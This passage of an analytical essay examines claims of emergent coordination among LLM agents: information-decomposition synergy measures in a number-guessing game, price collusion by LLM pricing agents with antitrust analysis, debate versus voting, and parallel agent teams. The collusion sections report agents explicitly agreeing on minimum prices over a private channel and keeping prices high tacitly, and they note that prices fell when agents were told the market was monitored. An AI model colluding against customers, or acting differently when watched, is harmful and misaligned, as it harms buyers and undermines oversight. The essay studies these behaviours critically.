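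If both agents instead copy down whether the lamp is on, each number carries the whole bit and the other adds nothing. This is redundancy. If the lamp simply follows the first agent's coin, the information is unique to that agent. Most real cases are mixtures, and partial information decomposition is a method for splitting them up. With R for redundancy, S for synergy, and U₁ and U₂ for what is unique to each agent:

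I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that these are three equations with four unknowns. The data determine the quantities on the left, but solving for the four on the right requires choosing a rule for one of them, and researchers have proposed many rules.

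The choice of rule can change the synergy a good deal. Suppose the lamp lights only if both agents write 1. Together the numbers carry 0.81 bits about the lamp, and each alone carries 0.31. A common rule sets the redundancy to the smaller of the two individual amounts, so R = 0.31 and S = 0.50. Another rule, which Riedl and Rosas work through for this lamp, defines synergy as the most that someone could reveal about the lamp without revealing anything about either number alone, and it gives S = 0.31.

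### Measuring ten agents over time

To apply this to the game, Riedl subtracts a tenth of the target from each agent's guess, which leaves the amount by which the agent exceeds or falls short of an equal share. Call this Xₖ for agent k. The group's error, V, is the sum of these amounts. He then reduces each series to two values, low and high, and calculates how well one round predicts the next. His main score, which the later paper writes as Ψ, is:

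Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

The first term measures how well the group's present error predicts its next error. The sum adds up how well each agent's guess alone predicts that next error. A positive score means that the group's error has more predictive information than the sum of the agents' separate contributions. Riedl treats this as a sign of "emergence", a property of the group that its individual members lack.

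Ten identical agents whose guesses alternate between 5 and 6 would score −9. Their error also alternates perfectly, so its current value gives one bit of information about its next value. Each agent's guess gives the same bit, and the formula subtracts it once per agent, which makes the score 1 − 10. A negative score is therefore inconclusive, because redundancy can hide synergy.

A positive score can also be misleading, because it can arise without coordination. Suppose that, in many separate pairs, two agents each toss a coin, write down 0 or 1, and repeat the number in the next round. The total counts as high only if both wrote 1. The total then gives 0.81 bits of information about its next value, and each agent's number gives 0.31 bits about that value, so Ψ is about 0.19. Neither agent has responded to anything, so the synergy comes only from the way the total combines their numbers.

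Riedl also used a measure for pairs, called emergence capacity. It is the synergy in two agents' current guesses about both of their next guesses, and he takes the median over all pairs in the group. For sets of three agents he calculates:

I₃ = I(Xᵢ,ₜ, Xⱼ,ₜ, Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

G₃ = I₃ − (the largest amount that any two of the three carry about Vₜ₊₁)

I₃ measures how well three agents together predict the group's next error, and G₃ measures how much the third agent adds to the best pair. Riedl describes a positive G₃ as synergy, but G₃ also includes any predictive information that the third agent provides by itself and the other two don't.

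### What each shuffle destroys

Since these scores can be positive without coordination, Riedl compares each game's score with the scores of shuffled versions of the same game. The paper describes three ways of shuffling.

| Shuffle | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Swap guesses among agents within each round | Each round's guesses and their total | Lasting roles, such as one agent always guessing high |
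| Shift each agent's series in time separately | Each agent's own sequence of guesses | The match between guesses made in the same round |
| Rearrange short blocks of rounds, moving all agents together | Guesses made in the same round, and very short sequences | Longer patterns over time |

If a score falls after agents swap guesses, it depended on who guessed what. Shifting each agent's series separately tests whether the score depended on how the guesses lined up. The paper's main text describes the second shuffle, but its appendix describes the block version for the tests that correct for bias. The difference is important because the block shuffle rearranges the rounds, which destroys the pattern an agent produces over many rounds just by following the feedback. A game can therefore score higher than its block-shuffled versions even if its agents never adjust to each other.

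Riedl tries to deal with this by removing trends before the comparison. In one version, he subtracts a straight-line trend from each agent's guesses. In another, he subtracts the guesses a simulated agent would make if it searched by halving. This second version is closer to the null model needed here.

### Three prompts and 600 games

The main experiment ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents for each of three prompts, at a temperature of 1. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended searching by halving. The persona prompt added a short biography for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and told agents, as a secondary approach, to consider what others might guess and adjust their own guess to complement the group. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind prompt, after the psychological term for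 working out what other people think.

The three prompts did not produce significantly different rates of success, but the sequences of guesses differed. A statistical model detected lasting differences between agents in more groups when the agents had personas, and in still more with the theory-of-mind prompt. It didn't matter which personas the agents had or how diverse the personas were. A persona may therefore work mainly as a label that distinguishes the agents' contexts before the first draw, which breaks the symmetry without relying on noise.

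The agents also referred to one another in their written reasoning. One theory-of-mind agent expected some to guess 4 or 5 and others 7 or 8, and chose 6. It seems to have been trying to fit in with the group, as the prompt had asked. The prompt also suggested that agents might have roles, such as guessing higher or lower, so the experiment can't show that they came up with complementary roles on their own.

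The clearest difference was in I₃, which was higher with the theory-of-mind prompt than with either of the others. Riedl and Rosas call their version of I₃ "total stability". It was indistinguishable from zero for the plain and persona prompts and clearly positive for the theory-of-mind prompt. They compare the theory-of-mind groups to a system in a deep "basin of attraction", a state it returns to after a disturbance. This comparison goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment did not disturb any of the groups to see whether they returned.

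Synergy, however, was weaker with the theory-of-mind prompt. On the pair measure, only 18 per cent of theory-of-mind groups scored significantly above their shuffled versions, compared with 37 per cent of plain groups and 44 per cent of persona groups. G₃ was also lower with the theory-of-mind prompt than with the plain one. Yet the project page describes both emergence scores as significantly elevated under the theory-of-mind prompt.

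The answer changes again with the method. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two, the pair measure gave these p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the null model were true:

| Removed before the test | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A straight-line trend | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| The guesses of a simulated searcher | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

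With the first method, every prompt except theory of mind shows synergy, but with the second, only theory of mind does. Riedl prefers the second because it removes what agents would do by following the feedback independently. He is probably right, but then the evidence for synergy in the plain and persona groups largely disappears on this measure. The remaining evidence, from the theory of mind group, has a p-value of 0.025, which would not pass the usual 0.05 threshold after a standard correction for testing three prompts.

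### Few significant games, but a significant total

For Ψ, only about 21 of the 600 games (3.5 per cent) had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 30 (5 per cent) expected by chance alone. Yet when Riedl combined the p-values from all the games, the pooled p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

He combined the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln(p) for all the games. If the null model is true, each game contributes 2 on average, so 600 games should give about 1,200, with a standard deviation of about 49. If every game had a p-value of exactly 0.2, none would be significant, but each would contribute about 3.2. The total would be about 1,930, which is about 15 standard deviations above the expected 1,200. Many games that each give weak evidence against the null model can therefore give strong evidence together.

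The appendix suggests that something like this happened. For each game, Riedl subtracted the median score of the shuffled versions from the real score. With no effect, about half of the differences should be positive, but in the raw data more than three quarters were. The median difference was only 0.19 bits. Because games are short, the scores of the shuffled versions vary widely, so an increase this small rarely puts the real score in the top 5 per cent. He used 200 shuffles for each game in the main analyses.

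About 3.3 per cent of the games played by Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, had a p-value below 0.05, nearly the same share as for GPT-4.1. But Llama's pooled p-value was 1, so the rest of its distribution must have been very different, with most games scoring no better than their shuffled versions.

The pooled test shows that the null model is wrong for at least some games, but not that agents coordinated in most games or that coordination is why the model fails. If following the feedback raises every score slightly and shuffling removes that increase, pooling 600 games will make this bias look like overwhelming evidence of coordination. Subtracting a straight-line trend reduced the median difference from 0.19 to 0.07 bits, so trends account for much of the difference. The remainder was still significant, as was the 0.11 bits left after subtracting the simulated searcher.

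The length of the games also matters. When Riedl used only the first 15 rounds, about 5 per cent of games were individually significant, but the pooled test still found an effect. With the first 10, he found a significant effect only for the theory-of-mind prompt.

### Too few rounds to measure information well

Short records also make mutual information look larger than it is. Three agents with two possible values each have eight joint states, and in a ten-round game most of these will occur once or not at all. A state that occurred once seems to predict the next error perfectly. Even if the agents' guesses were unrelated to the error, the simple estimate of I₃ would be about half a bit, out of a maximum of one bit.

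Sorting the guesses into just two groups, low and high, reduces this problem. Comparing them with shuffled data also helps, because the shuffled data have a similar bias. Riedl also used two standard corrections. One adds half a count to every possible combination, so that those that haven't occurred aren't treated as impossible. The other subtracts an estimate of the average inflation.

With this second correction and the "smaller of the two" rule for redundancy, the share of games with significant synergy on the pair measure fell from about 32 to 20 per cent. Riedl describes that rule as conservative because it tends to overstate redundancy. The equations above imply the opposite. Subtracting the last two from the first gives:

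S − R = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y)

The data determine the right-hand side, so any rule that overstates redundancy also overstates synergy by the same amount. The lower share of significant games is probably due more to the correction for small samples than to the rule.

The link between these measures and winning is also tentative. Neither synergy nor redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both were more likely to win (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need a common direction as well as different contributions. This is reasonable and matches research on human teams, but he assigned prompts at random, not levels of synergy, so something else may have raised both synergy and success. His test of whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved performance by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

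### Other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four more models. The table shows the share of groups that won.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas raised the success rate of every model, but adding the instruction to think about others lowered it for three of the four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the theory-of-mind groups did significantly worse than the plain ones. Riedl suggests that the model isn't capable enough to reason about other agents, so the instruction only hinders it.

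The small Llama model's results also show how ambiguous the measures are. Between 80 and 92 per cent of its groups, depending on the prompt, contained agents with lasting differences, but most of these groups lost. Their agents had distinct habits that didn't add up to the target. I₃ was significant in 15.8 per cent of the groups, compared with 2 per cent for GPT-4.1. Riedl attributes this to oscillation. When all the agents move up and down together, any three of them predict the next error very well. But he treats a high I₃ in GPT-4.1's theory-of-mind groups as a sign of alignment on a shared goal. A high I₃ means that the error is predictable, and an investigator has to look at the guesses to find out whether the group is approaching the target or oscillating.

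Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, had a different problem. Its agents often got stuck when their records seemed contradictory. An agent would note that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, then reread the instructions to look for a mistake. Some considered that the other players' guesses might be changing, but they had no way to check and kept repeating the same reasoning. The problem persisted at a temperature of 1. Riedl reduced it by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it. That instruction may also have helped by giving agents different roles, with some repeating their guesses while others changed theirs, so Qwen3's results aren't fully comparable with the other models' results.

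### Coordination toward a goal already in the prompt

Every agent in every group received the sentence "Your goal is to help your group sum to the mystery number." The plain groups had the same goal as the theory-of-mind groups, yet their total stability was indistinguishable from zero. The measures therefore detect, at best, how well the agents' guesses fit together in pursuing the goal, not whether the agents have it.

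Strong synergy also wouldn't reveal a goal that nobody had written down, since the pair of coin-tossing agents above has synergy but no goal. Riedl warns that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated cognition or consciousness, and notes that similar structure arises in simple systems, including models of how things spread from person to person.

Riedl and Rosas nevertheless argue that all claims of emergence in AI should rest on this kind of measure. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. Riedl is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The second paper's best argument is that researchers often call a group "more than the sum of its parts" without saying what would prove them wrong. Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to specify the parts, the outcome, the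 time lag, the rule for redundancy and the null model, and to state what each shuffle preserves and destroys. That information would help anyone trying to interpret the 600 games.

But Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the method leaves many of these choices to the researcher. Some properties that researchers want from a redundancy measure are incompatible, so no rule is best for every purpose. The full decomposition is also impractical for six or more agents, so a group of ten has to be studied through pairs and triplets. Even these results can be unclear. The original paper reports synergy in triplets that pairs can't account for, while a summary in the newer one locates the synergy in "agent pairs, not triplets".

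The definition of synergy also covers more than cooperation. Riedl and Rosas say that if an AI's question makes someone recall a fact that would otherwise have gone unused, the result is synergy by definition. Synergy can give an investigator reason to look further into whether agents are working together, but Riedl and Rosas recommend experiments before drawing conclusions about causes or mechanisms.

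The guessing game is poorly suited to the tests of a shared goal described earlier, because an agent has no separate interest to give up for the group. If one agent always said 50, the others would hear "too high" and lower their guesses, whether they were compensating for that agent or only responding to their own feedback. A simple variation would keep the game and the feedback unchanged but tell each agent that it is searching for a number alone. If those groups scored as high on synergy as the original ones, the scores would not depend on telling the agents to help a group.

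## Sellers that keep prices high

Unlike the agents in the guessing game, which all had the same target, competing sellers have opposed goals, because a customer who buys from one doesn't buy from another. They can still end up charging what a single owner of all the firms would charge, as though they were working together.

Economists study this with the Bertrand game, named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. In each round, every seller sets a price without knowing what the others will charge, and earns the difference between its price and its cost on each unit it sells. In the most competitive version, the goods are identical and every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. If one seller charges more than cost, a rival can profit by charging slightly less, so two sellers with the same costs should end up charging almost exactly what the goods cost them.

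### A price cut and a price war

A milder version lets the products differ a little, so a dearer seller keeps some customers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used this version. Each unit costs the seller $1, and seller 1's sales at prices p₁ and p₂ are:

q₁ = 100 × exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25) + exp((2 − p₂) / 0.25) + 1]

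This has the same form as the formula that turns a model's scores into token probabilities. Buyers choose between two products and buying nothing, which accounts for the 1. With prices rounded to the nearest cent, the profits per round are:

| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge $1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Seller 1 charges $1.66, seller 2 charges $1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

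The competitive price is $1.47, because neither seller can then earn more by changing only its own price. Joint profit is highest at $1.92. But if one seller charges $1.92, the other earns the most in that round by charging $1.66, which brings it an extra 7.3.

Suppose that a price war follows and both sellers charge $1.47 from then on. The undercutter loses 11.4 in every later round. If δ is the value it places on a dollar next round compared with a dollar now, undercutting doesn't pay as long as

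7.3 ≤ 11.4 × δ / (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least 0.39. A seller that is even moderately patient and expects a price cut to start a price war will therefore keep its price high purely out of self-interest. The same reasoning can sustain many prices between $1.47 and $1.92. As Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, the theory shows which outcomes are possible but doesn't predict which one sellers will reach.

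### Two prompts for one model

Fish and colleagues gave each of two firms its own GPT-4 agent and ran the game for 300 rounds. Each agent received both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. The researchers didn't tell either agent the demand formula or that its competitor was a program, and the two agents could communicate only through their prices.

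In both prompts, the researchers told the agent to maximise long-run profit. In the first, they added that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran each prompt 21 times and averaged prices over the last 50 rounds. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged $1.69 with the second prompt. The first led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above $1.92, and total profits close to the maximum.

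The second prompt gave agents no new information about demand. When the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more, agents answered yes all 20 times under each prompt. A third prompt, which stated that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, hardly changed the average price. This is not very surprising, since a mild preference for early profit leaves δ well above 0.39.

In February 2026, the researchers repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2, and the average price was $1.79.

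### Why the agents rarely undercut

Fish and colleagues tested whether fear of a price war was keeping prices up. They went back to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged 4 cents more on average than it had originally. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. Both kinds of replacement erased the agent's other notes, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

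The agents retaliated only mildly. Under the first prompt, an agent lowered its price by about 1 cent for every 10 cents its rival's price had fallen in the previous round, and roughly half of that response carried over to the next round. In the example above, a single cut from $1.92 to $1.66 would lead the rival to lower its price by less than 3 cents. That would cost the undercutter about 2.6 over all later rounds, compared with the 7.3 it had gained. Responses to large cuts may have been harsher than this average, but the average suggests that agents held back from undercutting because they expected a price war, not because they had experienced one.

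Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The second prompt again produced the lower prices, but agents responded more strongly to each other under it, which fits the retaliation account less well.

High prices can also arise without any threat. Bichler and colleagues tested UCB, a simple learning algorithm that tries prices and tracks its own profits. Two copies kept their prices near the highest allowed even when selling identical goods, although neither used its rival's price. According to *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), high prices are therefore not enough to establish collusion. The paper reports a test in which one trained pricing algorithm was forced to cut its price for a single round. The algorithms seemed to have learned to return to their usual price after a shock, without having a truly collusive strategy.

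### Where the result holds and where it fails

Garra's replication only partly succeeded. Under the first prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the joint-profit price. Under the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive price.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on another open model, DeepSeek-R1. Two agents with long horizons charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. This fell to 10 per cent when one of them prioritised immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. Three agents with long horizons charged 36 per cent more than the competitive price, but four charged only 11 per cent more and five only 3 per cent more. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely mattered, because the smaller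 one followed the larger one's lead.

Prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to the market. Bichler and colleagues started with a design close to Fish and colleagues' and changed one feature at a time, running each version five times. Prices stayed high when the model gave probabilities for several prices instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the round-by-round history with a summary, reduced the excess over the competitive price by roughly half. A version that combined all of these changes and updated prices only every 50 rounds removed most of the excess.

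This resembles the earlier test of removing a channel, and it suggests that the agents' reactions to visible prices kept prices up. But hiding a rival's price doesn't end the coupling, because an agent's own sales still depend on what the rival charges. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, an agent that couldn't see its rival's high price inferred from its own sales that it could charge more, and raised its price too.

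### With and without a private channel

In Anthropic's game, three to eight agents acted as sellers, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one of them wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

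In another condition, the agents couldn't communicate directly but could still see a public board of listings, and they matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone doesn't establish it. Sellers of identical goods would also match if competition had pushed prices down to just above 10, and Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were. Copies of one model may also choose the same price without looking at the board, as the agents that picked the same branch name may have done. If the agents match prices by reading the board, delaying its updates by a few rounds should make prices diverge whenever one seller changes its price.

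Even simple reactions can raise prices. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a program that raised its price by one step after making a sale and lowered it by one step after failing to make one. From the third round, the model copied the program's price. Buyers split evenly between sellers with equal prices, so the program always made a sale and kept raising its price, and the model followed. Both prices reached the maximum in round 21 and stayed there. The program could not have agreed to anything, because it had no representation of its rival.

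### What the law counts as agreement

American competition law treats Anthropic's two conditions differently. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to prove an agreement. Competitors that openly agree on minimum prices break the law whether or not the plan works, while those that only watch and match each other's prices generally don't.

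The Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel behaviour can be evidence of an agreement but is not itself an agreement. A cinema in suburban Baltimore wanted to show new films at the same time as the downtown cinemas, and every major distributor refused. The Court upheld a verdict for the distributors, each of which had its own business reasons to prefer downtown. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons to stay out, and said plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement.

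Lawyers call such additional facts "plus factors". They include contact between competitors, a motive to conspire, and behaviour that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. The last is hard to apply when there are few sellers, because declining to undercut a rival gives up profit today but, as the arithmetic above shows, can make sense without any agreement.

When the sellers are copies of one model, matching prices are weaker evidence of coordination than they would be if the sellers were independent human managers. A fair baseline would be the prices the copies set in isolated runs, given each firm's costs and sales but no information about rivals. Messages between the copies would be much stronger evidence, as would confidential data from several firms in one copy's context. Keppo and colleagues note that the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting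 software, targeted information-sharing.

The firms' knowledge also matters. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The Court inferred an agreement among the distributors because each went along knowing that the plan involved the others. By analogy, choosing a popular pricing model because it works well is innocent, but choosing it because competitors use it and it will keep prices up looks much more like joining a plan. A law firm that Fish and colleagues cite warns its clients against choosing a model for the second reason.

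A seller may also not know what its agent is doing. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, and its answer was no. It isn't settled whether courts would treat one agent's promise to another as the firm's own if nobody at the firm had authorised or read it.

### Should tacit coordination count?

Some argue that tacit coordination should be treated as agreement because customers pay the same high price whether sellers coordinate tacitly or explicitly. Richard Posner argued in *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws* (1969) that a seller who raises its price in the hope that rivals will follow is making an offer, which they accept by following. Algorithms strengthen the case because they can check rivals' prices constantly and respond at once, which makes coordination easier than it was for human managers.

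Donald Turner had given the main counterargument in *The Definition of Agreement under the Sherman Act* (1962). A seller that considers how its rivals will respond is doing what any sensible seller would do, and a court can't reasonably order it to ignore them. Posner himself, as a judge in a 2015 case about text message prices, wrote that tacit collusion does not violate Section 1.

To get around Turner's objection, Joseph Harrington proposed in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) that the law prohibit pricing programs that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones. An investigator can feed a program different price histories and see how it responds, whereas a court can't rerun a manager's decisions. For language models, the investigator would have to test the whole deployed system, because a sentence in the prompt or a summarised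 history can change the result.

Reading the agents' written reasoning would not be enough to tell whether they share a goal. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine models' written reasoning with what their prices responded to. With three sellers, GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour best, but the model kept prices above the competitive level. Also, if an agent accurately explains why it avoids a price war, that isn't evidence that it agreed with anyone to do so.

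Turner's side has the better argument about what "agreement" means. Posner's point about harm is still a good reason to regulate the outcome, which regulators could do without proving agreement. Garra tested two remedies on agents with the first prompt, measuring prices on a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the joint-profit price). Telling agents that someone was monitoring the market lowered the average price from 0.57 to 0.24. Deducting damages from their profits when prices stayed high lowered it to 0.08, even though the agents didn't know the rule. Each figure comes from only seven runs.

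### A joint plan for separate profits

Anthropic's agents with a private channel had a joint plan, like the business graduates who made a pact to help humanity by getting rich. They had discussed how to divide the market, and each agent's part depended on the others keeping to theirs. The agents that matched prices through the public board only needed to react to what they saw. In both conditions, each agent was instructed to maximise its own profit.

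A plan like this can collapse when an agent can gain by breaking it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Although the agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

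Sellers can keep prices high and still take customers from each other. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs with identical goods, one agent held the maximum price for the last 100 rounds. The other matched it in about two thirds of those rounds, and in the rest it went one step lower and took every customer. Together they earned 98 per cent of the greatest possible joint profit, but the second agent got 66 per cent of it.

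An investigator could test whether sellers care about their joint profit by announcing the last round in advance. No price war can follow that round, so in the example above, a seller that wants only its own profit will cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 and earn 41.0 instead of 33.7. A seller that wants the highest joint profit will stay at $1.92, because the cut would reduce the total from 67.4 to 61.2. A seller that has promised to keep its price up might also stay at $1.92, so the test is clearest for sellers that have made no agreement.

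## Teams compared with repeated solo runs

Developers usually give a team of agents a single task, whereas each of the sellers pursued its own profit. When a team solves a problem that defeats a lone agent, cooperation may not be the reason, because a team of twenty also uses about twenty times as much computing as one agent. The same computing could instead run one agent twenty separate times, so researchers have to compare the team with those runs to learn what contact between agents adds.

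### Many attempts at one task

If one run succeeds with probability p, then n separate runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a lone agent succeeds with probability p = 0.1, the chance that at least one of n = 20 independent agents succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or about 0.88. A team of twenty that succeeds 80 per cent of the time is eight times as successful as a lone agent, but it does worse than twenty agents that have no contact.

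This baseline requires a way to recognise a success, such as a test that a program must pass. If nobody can tell which of the twenty answers are right, picking one at random still succeeds only 10 per cent of the time.

The formula also holds only for one task at a time. Suppose that a model succeeds in 20 per cent of runs on half the tasks in a test and never succeeds on the other half. Its average success rate is 10 per cent, and twenty runs per task would solve about 49 per cent of the tasks. If a team solved 60 per cent, a researcher who put the average into the formula would expect 88 per cent and might wrongly conclude that contact between the agents had harmed the team's performance.

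### Voting and shared mistakes

When nobody can check the answers, a common method is to take the most frequent one. If five agents each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their answers are independent, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time. With 25 agents, this rises to 85 per cent.

Voting removes mistakes that vary from run to run, but not the correlated errors described earlier. Suppose a model is right in 80 per cent of runs on 70 per cent of questions, and in 20 per cent of runs on the rest, for an average of 62 per cent. With enough votes, its accuracy levels off at 70 per cent, because more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win on the harder questions. If the model had a 62 per cent chance of being right on every question, enough votes would bring its accuracy close to 100 per cent.

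### Debate or vote

In a debate, each agent first answers alone, then reads other agents' answers and may revise its own. After a few rounds, the group votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of the debate from that of the vote. They gave five copies of a small model seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to medicine. Agents read everyone's answers, read only some of them, or relied on a central agent to combine them. They tested each of these three designs for two, three or five rounds. The table shows average accuracy, and its debate column gives the best result from the nine combinations of design and length.

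| Model | One agent | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote was also cheaper. It needed five answers per question, while two rounds of debate needed fifteen.

For Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from the two sets of mathematical questions. On the other five sets, the best debate averaged 70.3 per cent and the vote 69.1. No set had more than 300 questions, so a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

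### A theorem about debate

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model of how an agent's belief changes. The belief is like an urn of marbles, with a colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a marble at random and putting it back. (In the paper, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and then uses them to draw an answer, which gives each answer the same overall chance as drawing from the urn.) After each round, the agent adds one marble of the matching colour for every answer it sees, including its own.

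Suppose that the urn holds S marbles, that a share p of them stand for the correct answer, and that c of the n answers the agent sees are correct. The new share is

p′ = (Sp + c) / (S + n)

If the agents that an agent reads have the same belief as it does on average, the expected value of c is np. The expected new share is then (Sp + np) / (S + n), which equals p. For example, an agent with six correct marbles out of ten will see, on average, three correct answers out of five, which makes the new share 9/15, again 0.6. If all five answers are correct, the share rises to 0.73, and if none is, it falls to 0.40. On average, debate leaves the agent as likely to be right as before, so the belief is a martingale, like the number of supporters under random copying.

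Debate can make the final vote worse. Five agents that answer independently, each right 60 per cent of the time, reach a correct majority 68 per cent of the time if they vote before debating. If they first copy each other at random until they all agree, the group is right only 60 per cent of the time, because the vote no longer combines independent answers.

The theorem assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them, so a careful proof has the same effect as a muddled guess. But people expect debate to help because a good argument should persuade more than a bad one, and the model leaves that out. It can show what debate does when arguments make no difference, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

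In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round. This suggests that good arguments did not persuade these small models much more than bad ones. Qwen's results on arithmetic are harder to reconcile with the theorem. The agents' vote was right on 99 per cent of questions without debate, but on only 67 per cent after three rounds in which each agent read all the others' answers. A lone agent was right on 81 per cent, so debate seems to have made the agents worse.

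### When debate helps

Choi and colleagues improved the results of debate by favouring correct answers. In one version, an agent that gave the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic from 50 to 68 per cent, and its average accuracy was well above the simple vote's. The method is impractical because it requires knowing the correct answer in advance. It also gives wrong agents several more attempts while correct agents keep their answers, so part of the gain probably comes from repeated sampling. A fairer baseline would give separate runs the same number of attempts and the same answer key.

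In two other versions of debate, the agents sometimes kept or adopted the majority's answer. Both usually did better than ordinary debate, but neither averaged more than 76.3 per cent, just below the vote without debate. Debate had a small advantage on medical questions when the agents had different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist. The best debate scored 84.2 per cent and the vote 82.4, a difference of five questions out of 272.

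### Ten teams of ten

A short exam question gives agents little to divide or build on. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 12 longer tasks that a program could score, including writing formal proofs and faster code for graphics processors. Each agent worked for 12 hours. The paper compared 100 agents working separately with the same number in ten teams of ten and, on four tasks, in a single team of 100. These agents were built on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. Team members shared a forum but had no assigned roles. The score for each arrangement was the best result any agent submitted.

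The ten teams beat the 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 per cent higher on average. They also beat the team of 100 on all four tasks.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for the expected best of N separate attempts. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best is

μ + σa

where a is the expected highest of N draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. On a machine-learning task called Graph Node Classification, a lone agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts:

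- best of 100 agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7
- best of ten teams: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1

Taking ten times as many samples raises the expected best score by only about one standard deviation, much less than the teams' 27-point head start. A team of 100 is a single sample, so it gains nothing from selection. It would need a much higher average to make up for that, but average scores fell on all four tasks when teams grew from 64 to 100 agents. The formula correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would win on nine of the 12 tasks. It did worst when the scores were far from a bell curve, for instance because many runs failed.

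The most direct way to test whether contact between agents helps is to compare a team of ten with the best of ten separate agents, since both use ten agents for the same time. On Graph Node Classification, the team averaged 79.0 and the best separate agent averaged 69.1. Teams did better on eight of the 12 tasks, so contact usually helped.

The forum posts suggest that this happened because agents shared and built on each other's results. Agents mostly posted what they had tried and how it had scored. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Wang and colleagues think the same copying makes large teams settle on one approach too early.

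But teams did worse than separate agents on three tasks, whatever the budget, when one agent managed all the work and the others could not communicate directly. The workers had to wait for the manager to assign tasks and could share discoveries only through it.

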